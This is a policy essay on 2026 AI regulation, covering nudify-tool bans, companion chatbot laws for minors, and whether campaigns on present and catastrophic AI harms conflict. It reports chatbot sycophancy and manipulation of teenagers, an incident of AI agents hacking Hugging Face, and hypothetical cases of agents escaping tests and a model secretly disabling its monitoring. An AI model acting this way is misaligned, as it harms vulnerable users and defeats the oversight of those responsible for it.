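This is a convincing defense of the deadline, but it does not explain why the law lacks other safeguards. American copyright law also makes platforms respond quickly to complaints, yet it lets users contest a removal and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Congress could have kept the 48 hours and added both safeguards. Ferguson asked platforms to explain to victims why they had refused a request, but in Mondaq's account he did not ask them to give a similar explanation to users whose posts they delete. The rule is too new for anyone to know how often people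 will abuse it.

### Bans on the tools

The Take It Down Act applies only once someone has published an image or threatened to. Minnesota and the European Union have tried to act earlier by banning the tools used to make the images.

Minnesota's law prohibits "nudification" technology. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agreed with the company, although he thought nudify apps and the use of Grok to undress people in images deserved public contempt. He called the law "ridiculously overbroad", meaning that it would also forbid speech that the First Amendment protects. A ban on the technology itself is difficult to write because general image software can make many lawful pictures as well as abusive ones.

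The European ban tries to avoid this problem by focusing on purpose and consent. It prohibits AI systems intended to create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and requires companies to have safeguards against such use. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reports that companies may still offer tools for intimate images if everyone shown has explicitly agreed, and that some artistic, cartoon and medical uses are exempt. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that the ban was "not a strict prohibition" because it depended on a system's intended purpose.

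Critics of the European approach told Soares that victims might struggle to meet its requirement that they be identifiable, and that people from different cultures disagree about what is intimate. Some Muslim women, for example, might consider a non-sexual AI picture of them without a hijab a serious violation. When the European Parliament approved the ban in June 2026, many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce it.

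The EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes has applied since December 2, 2026. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the European Commission had published only draft guidelines on how the ban works and was accepting comments until January 8, 2027.

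On the first day, the Commission also used a separate law on online services to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop nudify apps from spreading and prevent minors from downloading them. If Thorn's small group of young creators is typical, most students get these tools from app stores. Pressuring the stores might therefore help schools more than fining app makers, who can be hard to find and can relaunch the same product under a new name.

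## Youth online-safety coalitions and AI chatbots

Youth groups that began by campaigning about social media now make similar demands about AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. They want lawmakers to regulate how companies design these products, rather than leave children and parents to cope with them. California and New York passed laws of this kind in 2026. Adult-run organizations did most of the documented work on those laws. Young people disagree about how strict the rules should be.

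### From social media to chatbots

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code, whose young supporters went on to form Design It For Us, required companies to give children strong privacy settings by default and put children's well-being first when it conflicted with profit. It also required them to assess features that prolong use, such as autoplay and rewards for time spent. A federal judge blocked the code in September 2023 after a technology trade group challenged it on free speech grounds.

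The same approach can be applied to chatbots with few changes. The coalition promoting similar "Kids Code" laws in other states added chatbot protections to its 2026 model bill, according to Pluribus News' *Chatbot risks prompt expansion of Kids Code bills* (2025).

Design It For Us filed a brief with Encode and the Young People's Alliance in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge let the case proceed in May 2025 on the theory that a chatbot can be a defective product, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The brief may have made no difference, since Garcia's own lawyers also wanted the case to proceed.

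The LOG OFF Movement has mostly kept its focus on social media. But its founder, Emma Lembke, told senators in 2023 about apps that took hours of her day, and campaigners now see the same problem in AI companions.

In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance joined Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, a professionally run legal advocacy group, in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about the companion app Replika. The groups accused Replika's maker, Luka, of deceptive marketing and product design (Tech Justice Law Project, *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, 2025). *Time* reported the complaint on January 28 (Chow, *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing*, 2025). Adam Billen, then Encode's vice president of public policy, called Replika "a manipulative platform engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data". These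 are accusations, and the FTC does not have to investigate every complaint it receives.

That June the alliance signed a second complaint, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), about chatbots that pose as therapists. The alliance was the only youth group among the 22 signers. The others were mostly consumer, privacy and labor organizations.

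### How a companion keeps people talking

A companion app such as Replika or Character.AI lets users choose a character's personality and often its appearance. The character can keep up a relationship over many conversations, and some apps send notifications to start a new conversation. Some offer romance or sex, and others mental health support. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT can also act as companions, because they can remember earlier chats and use emotional language.

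Part of chatbots' appeal comes from their training. Developers adjust a language model using people's ratings of its answers, and raters tend to favor answers that agree with them. The model therefore learns to flatter and agree, which is known as sycophancy. A company that earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot has little reason to remove this tendency.

A chatbot's agreement is most dangerous in a crisis, when a person may need someone to disagree. Researchers at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London describe a loop they call an "echo chamber of one", in which a vulnerable user states a false belief, the chatbot supports it, and the user pushes the conversation further in that direction. This is a theory about how harm could happen, and it doesn't show how often it does.

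### Evidence on teenage use and harm

Surveys suggest that AI companions are common among teenagers. In a Common Sense Media survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72 percent had tried one and 52 percent used them at least a few times a month (El Cronista, *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, 2026). According to a report by Minnesota's attorney general, roughly half of teenagers use companions, 24 percent at least weekly and 11 percent daily. These figures depend on what counts as a companion, and they measure use rather than harm.

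The best experimental evidence is about sycophancy. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Stanford computer scientists compared AI answers with answers from people recruited online. The AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than the people did. After one exchange with a sycophantic system, participants were more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to take responsibility for it or repair it. They also came to trust the system more and wanted to keep using it. These findings support the campaigners' account of the mechanism, but they do not show how using a companion chatbot for months affects teenagers.

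Evidence about severe mental illness is weaker. A psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has treated 15 patients with delusions linked to long chatbot use, and OpenAI's data suggest that about 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure is specific to teenagers or shows how many of these people would have become ill without a chatbot.

Most of the public argument rests on individual deaths. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many involving children. One lawsuit concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023. Law enforcement's analysis of her phone showed that Character.AI bots had started sexual conversations, some of which she asked them to stop. Her family also alleged that the bots manipulated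 her and encouraged her to isolate herself.

The logs are strong evidence of what the bots wrote, but they can't establish by themselves that the conversations caused her death. No court decided that question, because Character.AI settled with her family, as well as Garcia and others, in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, are still suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

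Roughly half of teenagers use AI companions, so some who die by suicide will have used one even if it played no part. A list of cases therefore cannot establish whether companions raise the overall risk of suicide. Cases in which safeguards failed are enough to justify requiring better ones, but a complete ban needs stronger evidence because it would also affect the many teenagers who come to no harm.

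### SB 243 and the bill Newsom vetoed

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, relies mainly on disclosure and crisis protocols. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

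Reminders that a companion chatbot isn't a person may do little, since research cited by the California committee suggests that many users already know this and become attached anyway. NPR reports that consumer advocates consider SB 243 friendly to industry, yet bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed it. Some of the state laws passed in 2026 also exempt most of the popular chatbots. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that states had enacted 11 chatbot laws in 2026 by June 23. It classes seven of them as protecting minors from "extreme harms" rather than from manipulative design.

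Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexual conversations. Newsom said the restriction could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors.

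He had a point. Developers can't guarantee what a language model will write in every conversation, so the safest response for a company would have been to exclude minors. Supporters could reply that a company shouldn't sell children a product it can't make safe. Later that month, after several lawsuits, Character.AI said it would bar users under 18 anyway.

### Common Sense Media's ballot measure with OpenAI

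After the veto, AB 1064's adult-run sponsor, Common Sense Media, turned to a ballot measure, which voters can pass without the governor's approval. OpenAI prepared a competing measure, and in January 2026 the two organizations agreed on a joint one. It went well beyond SB 243, covering age checks, risk assessments, content limits, privacy, audits and enforcement.

A coalition of child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations objected in a March 18 open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an adult-run advocacy group, later said the measure had "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement.

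The dispute was partly about method. A deal with OpenAI reduced the risk that the company would spend heavily to defeat the measure, and it avoided another veto. But it also let a company that was being sued over a teenager's death help write the rules for its own product. Mistakes would have been hard to correct, since California legislators generally can't amend a voter-approved measure unless the measure allows it or voters agree.

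Common Sense Media and OpenAI stopped pursuing the measure. Its critics got their way on the method, but much of its content survived in two bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, which legislators based on its framework.

### Adam's Law in California

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. It replaced SB 243's rules for minors with much more detailed ones. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot to children, a company must assess the risks and document how it will reduce them, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026).

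The default settings limit children to one hour with a companion at a time and two hours a day, and turn notifications off. The companion must not remember earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. In certain cases, companies must also notify parents if a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

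Encode supported the bill and asked for a stronger one. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, sponsored it himself, so Encode did not have the formal role it had on SB 53. Other supporters included the parents' group Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Los Angeles school district. OpenAI announced its support on the day Newsom signed the bill.

Some advocates still thought it restricted too little of the product. A teachers' union wanted California to ban companion chatbots from simulating intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The Children's Advocacy Institute, based at a law school, pointed to a New York bill that came closer to a full ban.

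### New York's rules on design

New York's bill, S9051, passed the legislature unanimously in June 2026, and Governor Hochul signed it on October 28. It bars companion chatbots from using 12 kinds of feature with anyone under 18, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A companion may not claim to be human or to have feelings, flatter a child, encourage secrecy, or present itself as a child's friend, romantic partner or mentor. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* adds that it may not ask emotional questions unprompted or bring up private health information from an earlier chat.

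The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to delete models that it trained on unlawfully collected data. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's law regulates the simulated relationship between a chatbot and a child, while California's mainly limits how long and on what terms children can have one. New York's law more directly addresses what the youth groups object to in companion chatbots, but it is harder to interpret. *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups called it unconstitutionally vague and too broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a homework chatbot tells a discouraged student "I'm sure you can do this", the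 statement could be read as an opinion, flattery or simple politeness.

More than 20 organizations and 300 mental health practitioners endorsed the bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) credits the attorney general, advocates and the bill's two sponsors with writing it, and says that both the Project and the Kids Code Coalition lobbied for the bill in the final week. It does not single out any youth-led group.

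Youth organizations have had a similarly small documented part in the professionals' proposals. #HalfTheStory and the American Youth Association are among the endorsers of the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill by the privacy organization EPIC and two other adult-run groups.

### Parental controls and bans in Congress

Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology (CHATBOT) Act in April 2026. It would give parents most of the control over minors' chatbot use. Children under 13 would need a family account to use a chatbot, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), and teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account. Companies would have to turn on the most protective settings by default and refer suicidal minors to help.

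The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act on August 5. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists Encode among 18 supporting groups, alongside the American Federation of Teachers and several conservative organizations. Encode's support is consistent with its policy of checking child safety bills for free speech problems, though the listing doesn't show whether Encode asked for changes.

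*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls the bill flawed but praises its emphasis on parents. Parental controls let families make different choices, but they help least when parents don't know their child uses a chatbot or don't have time to manage the settings. Maria Raine, Adam's mother, said many parents "did not understand the dangers back then".

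The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go furthest by banning AI companions for minors and requiring companies to verify users' ages. A third bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and manipulative features that maximize use, according to EPIC (2026). The Commerce Committee's version would also bar chatbots from retaining a minor's personal information for more than 30 days without a parent's consent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026).

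| Measure | Main remedy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Disclosure and crisis protocols | Law; SB 1119 replaced its rules for minors |
| California AB 1064 | Ban on offering minors companions capable of certain harms | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| California SB 1119 | Risk assessments, time limits, parental controls and audits | Signed September 10, 2026 |
| New York S9051 | Ban on 12 kinds of feature for minors | Signed October 28, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
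| GUARD Act | Ban on companions for minors | Not law as of the October recess |
| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts and parental consent | Through committee; not law as of the October recess |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limits on memory, advertising and manipulative features | Through committee; not law as of the October recess |

The broader Kids Online Safety Act stalled after committee approval. It had 75 Senate cosponsors, but in October Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it without a full vote. The House had passed a version without the Senate's "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Paul thought this duty would push companies to restrict lawful speech, while the bill's Senate sponsors would not accept a law without it.

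### Young people on both sides of age checks

Rules for minors apply only if a company knows who is a minor, so most of these laws lead to age checks. Design It For Us, Encode and the Young People's Alliance have all supported stronger regulation of technology for young users. Other young people have fought age checks. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, the student group that also works on school web filters, sued Texas in October 2025 over a law that required app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor could download an app. A federal judge blocked the law that December. The case was about app stores, but the same objections apply to age checks for chatbots.

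One objection to age checks is privacy, because requiring an identity document or a face scan creates sensitive data about everyone, including adults. California tries to avoid this with a separate law that lets parents enter a child's age when they set up a device, which then sends apps only an age bracket. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't rely solely on government ID, and to delete the age data afterward. Until a company confirms that a user is an adult, it must apply the rules for minors.

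In *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*, a Common Sense Media report, Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues (2026) argue that errors in age checks matter less when they give an adult extra privacy than when they cut an adult off from lawful material. By this reasoning, age checks are easier to defend for New York's rules on features than for the GUARD Act's ban. They also report that more than half of adults polled support age verification for AI, but teenagers are the ones who would lose access.

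Parental surveillance is a separate worry. As introduced, the CHATBOT Act required controls that let parents "access and monitor a child's conversations with a chatbot", according to *Curtis, Colleagues Introduce Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids’ AI Chatbot Use* (Office of Senator Curtis). A teenager who is gay and hasn't told their parents, or whose parents are abusive, might then stop asking for help. Supporters answer that parents can't respond to a crisis they don't know about. Alerts for serious danger, as in Adam's Law, are a reasonable compromise because they tell parents about an emergency without showing them every conversation, though an alert could still put a child at risk if the parent is the danger.

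Strict limits may also take away useful support. According to research cited by the California committee, people value AI companions because they are comforting, always available and nonjudgmental, and the companions often supplement human relationships rather than replace them. For teenagers with few people to talk to, a two-hour limit or a ban on simulated friendship could remove a source of support before anyone provides a better one. But the people who depend most on a companion are also most at risk if it handles a crisis badly.

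Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, suggested applying California's bill to all users, which would have removed much of the need to check ages. The final law lets companies choose to do this. But a company that did so would have to start adults with the same daily limits as children, and could lift those limits only for users it knew were adults. Few companies that profit from long conversations are likely to choose this option.

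## Joining present harms and catastrophic risk in one campaign

Encode has argued since 2023 that one campaign can deal with both present harms and catastrophic risk. Writing as Encode Justice, it made the case with the Future of Life Institute in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an open letter of October 25, 2023, to eight members of Congress. One recipient, Jay Obernolte, later co-wrote the draft law that would have frozen some state AI rules.

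The two groups wrote that AI governance "is not zero-sum", because the same rules could limit bias, disinformation and job losses and also make future systems safer. They wanted Congress to create a federal licensing system for general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest checks for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would have looked for discrimination and manipulation, as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have had to show that it was fair and safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

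This proposal assumes that both kinds of harm come from companies deciding for themselves when a system is ready. If so, the same tools should help with both. An outside tester can check whether a chatbot starts sexual conversations with children and whether it explains how to grow a pathogen. Published test results let parents and security officials see what a company knew. An employee who finds either problem needs protection from being fired for reporting it. A company that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent both.

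Present harms might also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of today's AI could worsen other threats to humanity. For example, disinformation might weaken a country's response to a pandemic. The paper does not estimate the size of this effect, so campaigners can cite it as a reason to care about both problems, but cannot use it to decide how to divide their time between them.

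Congress has not created the licensing system. Encode has instead worked on separate laws for frontier models, chatbots and intimate images.

### What incident reporting would catch

California's SB 53 shows how far a duty to report incidents can cover both present harms and catastrophic risk. It requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident: catastrophic harm, injury from loss of control of a model, injury from theft of or tampering with a model, and deception by a model that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Harm counts as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

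The table applies these definitions to eight events, most of them hypothetical, and assumes that a frontier developer made the model.

| Event | Must the developer report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot | Probably not | One death, and no clear loss of control |
| Sixty users die by suicide in separate cases | Probably not | The deaths do not come from a single incident |
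| Students make nude images of classmates | No | None of the four definitions fits |
| An attacker uses a model's expert advice to make a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes | Catastrophic harm |
| Police stop the same attacker before anyone is hurt | Probably not | The harm did not happen |
| Thieves copy an unreleased model, and nobody is hurt | No | Theft counts only if it leads to death or injury |
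| AI agents escape a test and hack another company, and nobody is hurt | Only in some cases | The damage must be catastrophic, or a model must have deceived its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk |
| A model secretly disables its monitoring during ordinary work, which clearly raises catastrophic risk | Yes | Deception counts even if nobody is hurt |

A lawyer might argue that a chatbot was out of control if it encouraged suicide against its developer's instructions, but that would stretch the term. The duty would not apply to many companion apps anyway, because the companies that run them have not trained a model large enough to count as frontier AI.

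SB 53 therefore covers almost none of the chatbot harms that bring parents to hearings. It also leaves out several events that could warn the state of a catastrophe, such as a foiled attack or a stolen model.

One law could cover both present harms and catastrophic risks, but it would need a second list of incidents and would have to define some companies by their users rather than their computing power. One office could handle both lists with the same reporting form and penalties, which would help states that struggle to hire experts. It would also need a way to make sure staff don't miss one report about a dangerous model among thousands about distressed users. The case for sharing is therefore much stronger for staff and procedures than for legal definitions.

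### Does talk of catastrophe distract from people harmed now?

Critics of a joint campaign worry that catastrophic risk will draw attention away from present harms. In 2023, some progressives in the AI community criticized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They said talk of an apocalyptic future distracted from harms that AI companies were already causing, TIME reported. The editors of *Nature* made the same complaint that year, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that his group's later statement on extinction risk concerned both near-term and long-term dangers.

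*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did bring in money, that would not necessarily draw attention away from present harms. The paper more readily accepts the argument's claim that technology executives could distract from these harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation.

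Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk draws people's attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

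Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of harm. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing. The researchers corrected for making many comparisons, because some would look significant by chance.

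| Rating | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| Same | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Same | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Same | Third | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
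| Same | Third | +0.07 | No |

The drop in the impact rating is the only sign of distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes's sympathies don't seem to explain the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, reports that she called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, and criticizes her for the phrase.

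The experiments can't settle the whole dispute, because participants could rate both harms highly, while a senator with time for one hearing or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

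Encode's history gives critics some support. In the 2023 letter, the group promised not "to abandon our unfinished efforts to mitigate existing harms", but its original cause, algorithmic bias, no longer appears on its home page. Encode still works on present harms, mainly harms to children, which win broad sympathy. Its interest in catastrophic risk may not be the only reason for this choice, since a small staff cannot do everything.

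### Which messages move people

Another objection is that, even if the two causes can share an audience, present harms will win the votes and the resulting laws will do little about catastrophe. There is good evidence that people respond more to present harms.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, so people may resist the idea of extinction more than the idea of a catastrophe.

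The researchers suggest that extinction messages are weak because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They recommend campaigning on everyday concerns first, to create public demand for broader rules on AI.

Their test only shows which messages did better than others. A message could come last and still persuade many people, and the test did not measure whether any message increased support for a law. The researchers also work for advocacy and communications organizations, which have a practical interest in finding a message that works.

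A British experiment had a similar result for extinction but not for jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, describes a trial by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. In March 2026, the group had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

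The post also compares an AI safety march in London, which only about 300 people joined, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which more than 1,800 people signed. That comparison is weak because signing a petition takes far less effort than marching. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the funding proposal for Social Change Lab's research, warns that messages that work in an experiment may fail in a real campaign.

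Neither experiment tested a message that combined the two kinds of harm, but Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that did. In these dial tests, participants continuously recorded their reactions to a script that began with current problems such as job losses and harm to children, moved to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposed rules.

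In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

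The August script also added an acknowledgment that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to different scripts, and it did not report how many people took part, so it is impossible to tell from these groups how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story.

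In a July study, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. If this holds for the wider public, a campaign can win support for rules on frontier AI without first convincing people that AI might cause mass death.

Few studies measure how framing changes support for regulation. One of them, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. This suggests that industry optimism can weaken a campaign, but the experiment did not cover catastrophic risk.

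*The AI Safety Majority*, an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the framing. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is close to what frontier AI campaigners want. In the same poll, 84 percent agreed that Congress should make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed. That figure may be too high, because people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them.

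A better experiment would randomly assign people to read about present harms, catastrophic risk or both and then ask whether they support a specific bill. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI policy in their second experiment but did not report the answers in their article.

### Do present harms lead to laws on catastrophe?

Revanur's view of politics supports this objection. She told 80,000 Hours that government mostly responds to crises and often "over-anchors" to the most recent kind. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, for example, policymakers concentrated on cyberattacks and gave little attention to fairly easy steps to prepare for biological threats. By the same reasoning, anger about a teenager's death will probably produce a chatbot law. California's chatbot laws fit this pattern, since they regulate how companion chatbots interact with users and don't address weapons.

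The forum post acknowledges that children, jobs and data centers are "a long way" from frontier governance, but argues that laws can expand in scope. Its example is Britain's Online Safety Act. A coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram. Her father and campaigners turned the case into an argument about how companies design their platforms. The law that followed went far beyond the original problem. Ministers can add new offenses to it, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

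This is good evidence that a law on one online harm can expand to cover others, but much weaker evidence that it will expand to cover biological weapons or loss of control. A regulator that checks what children see online would need different experts and legal powers to inspect an unreleased model. Campaigners who want both kinds of protection will probably have to ask for both from the start. Revanur says Encode looks for political candidates who take catastrophic risk seriously and have ambitious plans on job losses and child safety, but that this combination has been "hard to find so far".

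### What a broad coalition gives up

Even if campaigners ask for action on both present harms and catastrophic risk, their coalition may end up supporting only what all its members can accept. Hendrycks tried to avoid this problem with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which was 22 words long. He told the NZ Herald that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". Encode Justice took the opposite approach the next year with a plan containing 22 demands. A short statement can attract signatures from people who disagree about almost everything else, but it doesn't give legislators specific measures to put in a bill.

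Protesters face a similar tradeoff. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, organized the London march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the two groups took part in equal numbers and calls the march a great success of coalition building. The groups could march past OpenAI's office together without agreeing on what a law should require.

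Encode's campaign against federal preemption had the same advantage, because its partners only had to oppose preemption. When 80,000 Hours asked Revanur whether a coalition would push Encode toward the lowest common denominator, she called this "a fair concern". She said Encode keeps "very clear internal bright lines" about what it will support and tells partners when a bill goes too far.

Revanur's only specific example of a limit was Nathan Calvin's review of partners' child safety bills for free speech concerns. She said Encode values free speech and child safety equally. This limit matters because frightened legislators may accept broad restrictions on what chatbots can tell teenagers. But Revanur did not name a bill that Encode had refused to support, so outsiders can't judge how strict its limits are.

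Encode made its largest known concessions to opponents, not partners. The sponsors of SB 53 gave up outside audits during negotiations, and there is no sign that parents or unions asked them to. Liability has been even harder to win. Revanur said the word "liability" was "politically toxic" in the fight over SB 1047, although that bill did not propose strict liability, which would make companies pay for harm even if they had been careful.

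Encode now often starts with something a few companies already do voluntarily, such as publishing a safety plan, and tries to require it of the whole industry. Revanur expects to ask for more as the risks grow, and thinks SB 1047 may have hurt the cause because it required too much too soon. This approach has produced laws, but they are far weaker than the 2023 proposal, which would have kept a dangerous system off the market until its developer could show it was safe.

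## How young and older people differ on AI risk and regulation

Youth groups that campaign on AI often claim to speak for a generation, as Encode Justice did in its 2024 plan. Polls can test whether young people in general want something different from older people. In the United States, young adults use AI more than older adults do, and their worry about it has recently grown faster. But they support regulation about as much as most older groups, and there is little recent evidence on how fear of catastrophe varies by age.

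### The main poll figures

The most detailed comparisons come from two 2026 surveys by the Pew Research Center. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers the February survey, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) covers the June survey. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026), a telephone poll from March, groups adults by birth year: Gen Z (1997–2008), millennials (1981–1996), Gen X (1965–1980), baby boomers (1946–1964) and the silent generation (1928–1945).

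Two other surveys cover only young people, so they can't show a gap between generations. They are the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* from fall 2025 and Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), which surveyed people aged 14 to 29.

Several polls followed the AI incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the main results of a poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives that poll's figures by age. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results of a Politico poll.

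| Question | Poll, date and sample | Wording | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Pew Research Center, Feb. 17–23, 2026; 5,119 adults | "ever use AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot" | 18–29: 66%; 30–49: 61%; 50–64: 42%; 65+: 23% |
| General concern | McClain and Park, June 22–28, 2026; 3,488 adults | "more concerned than excited" about the increased use of AI in daily life | 18–29: 55%; 30–49: 51%; 50–64: 47%; 65+: 59% |
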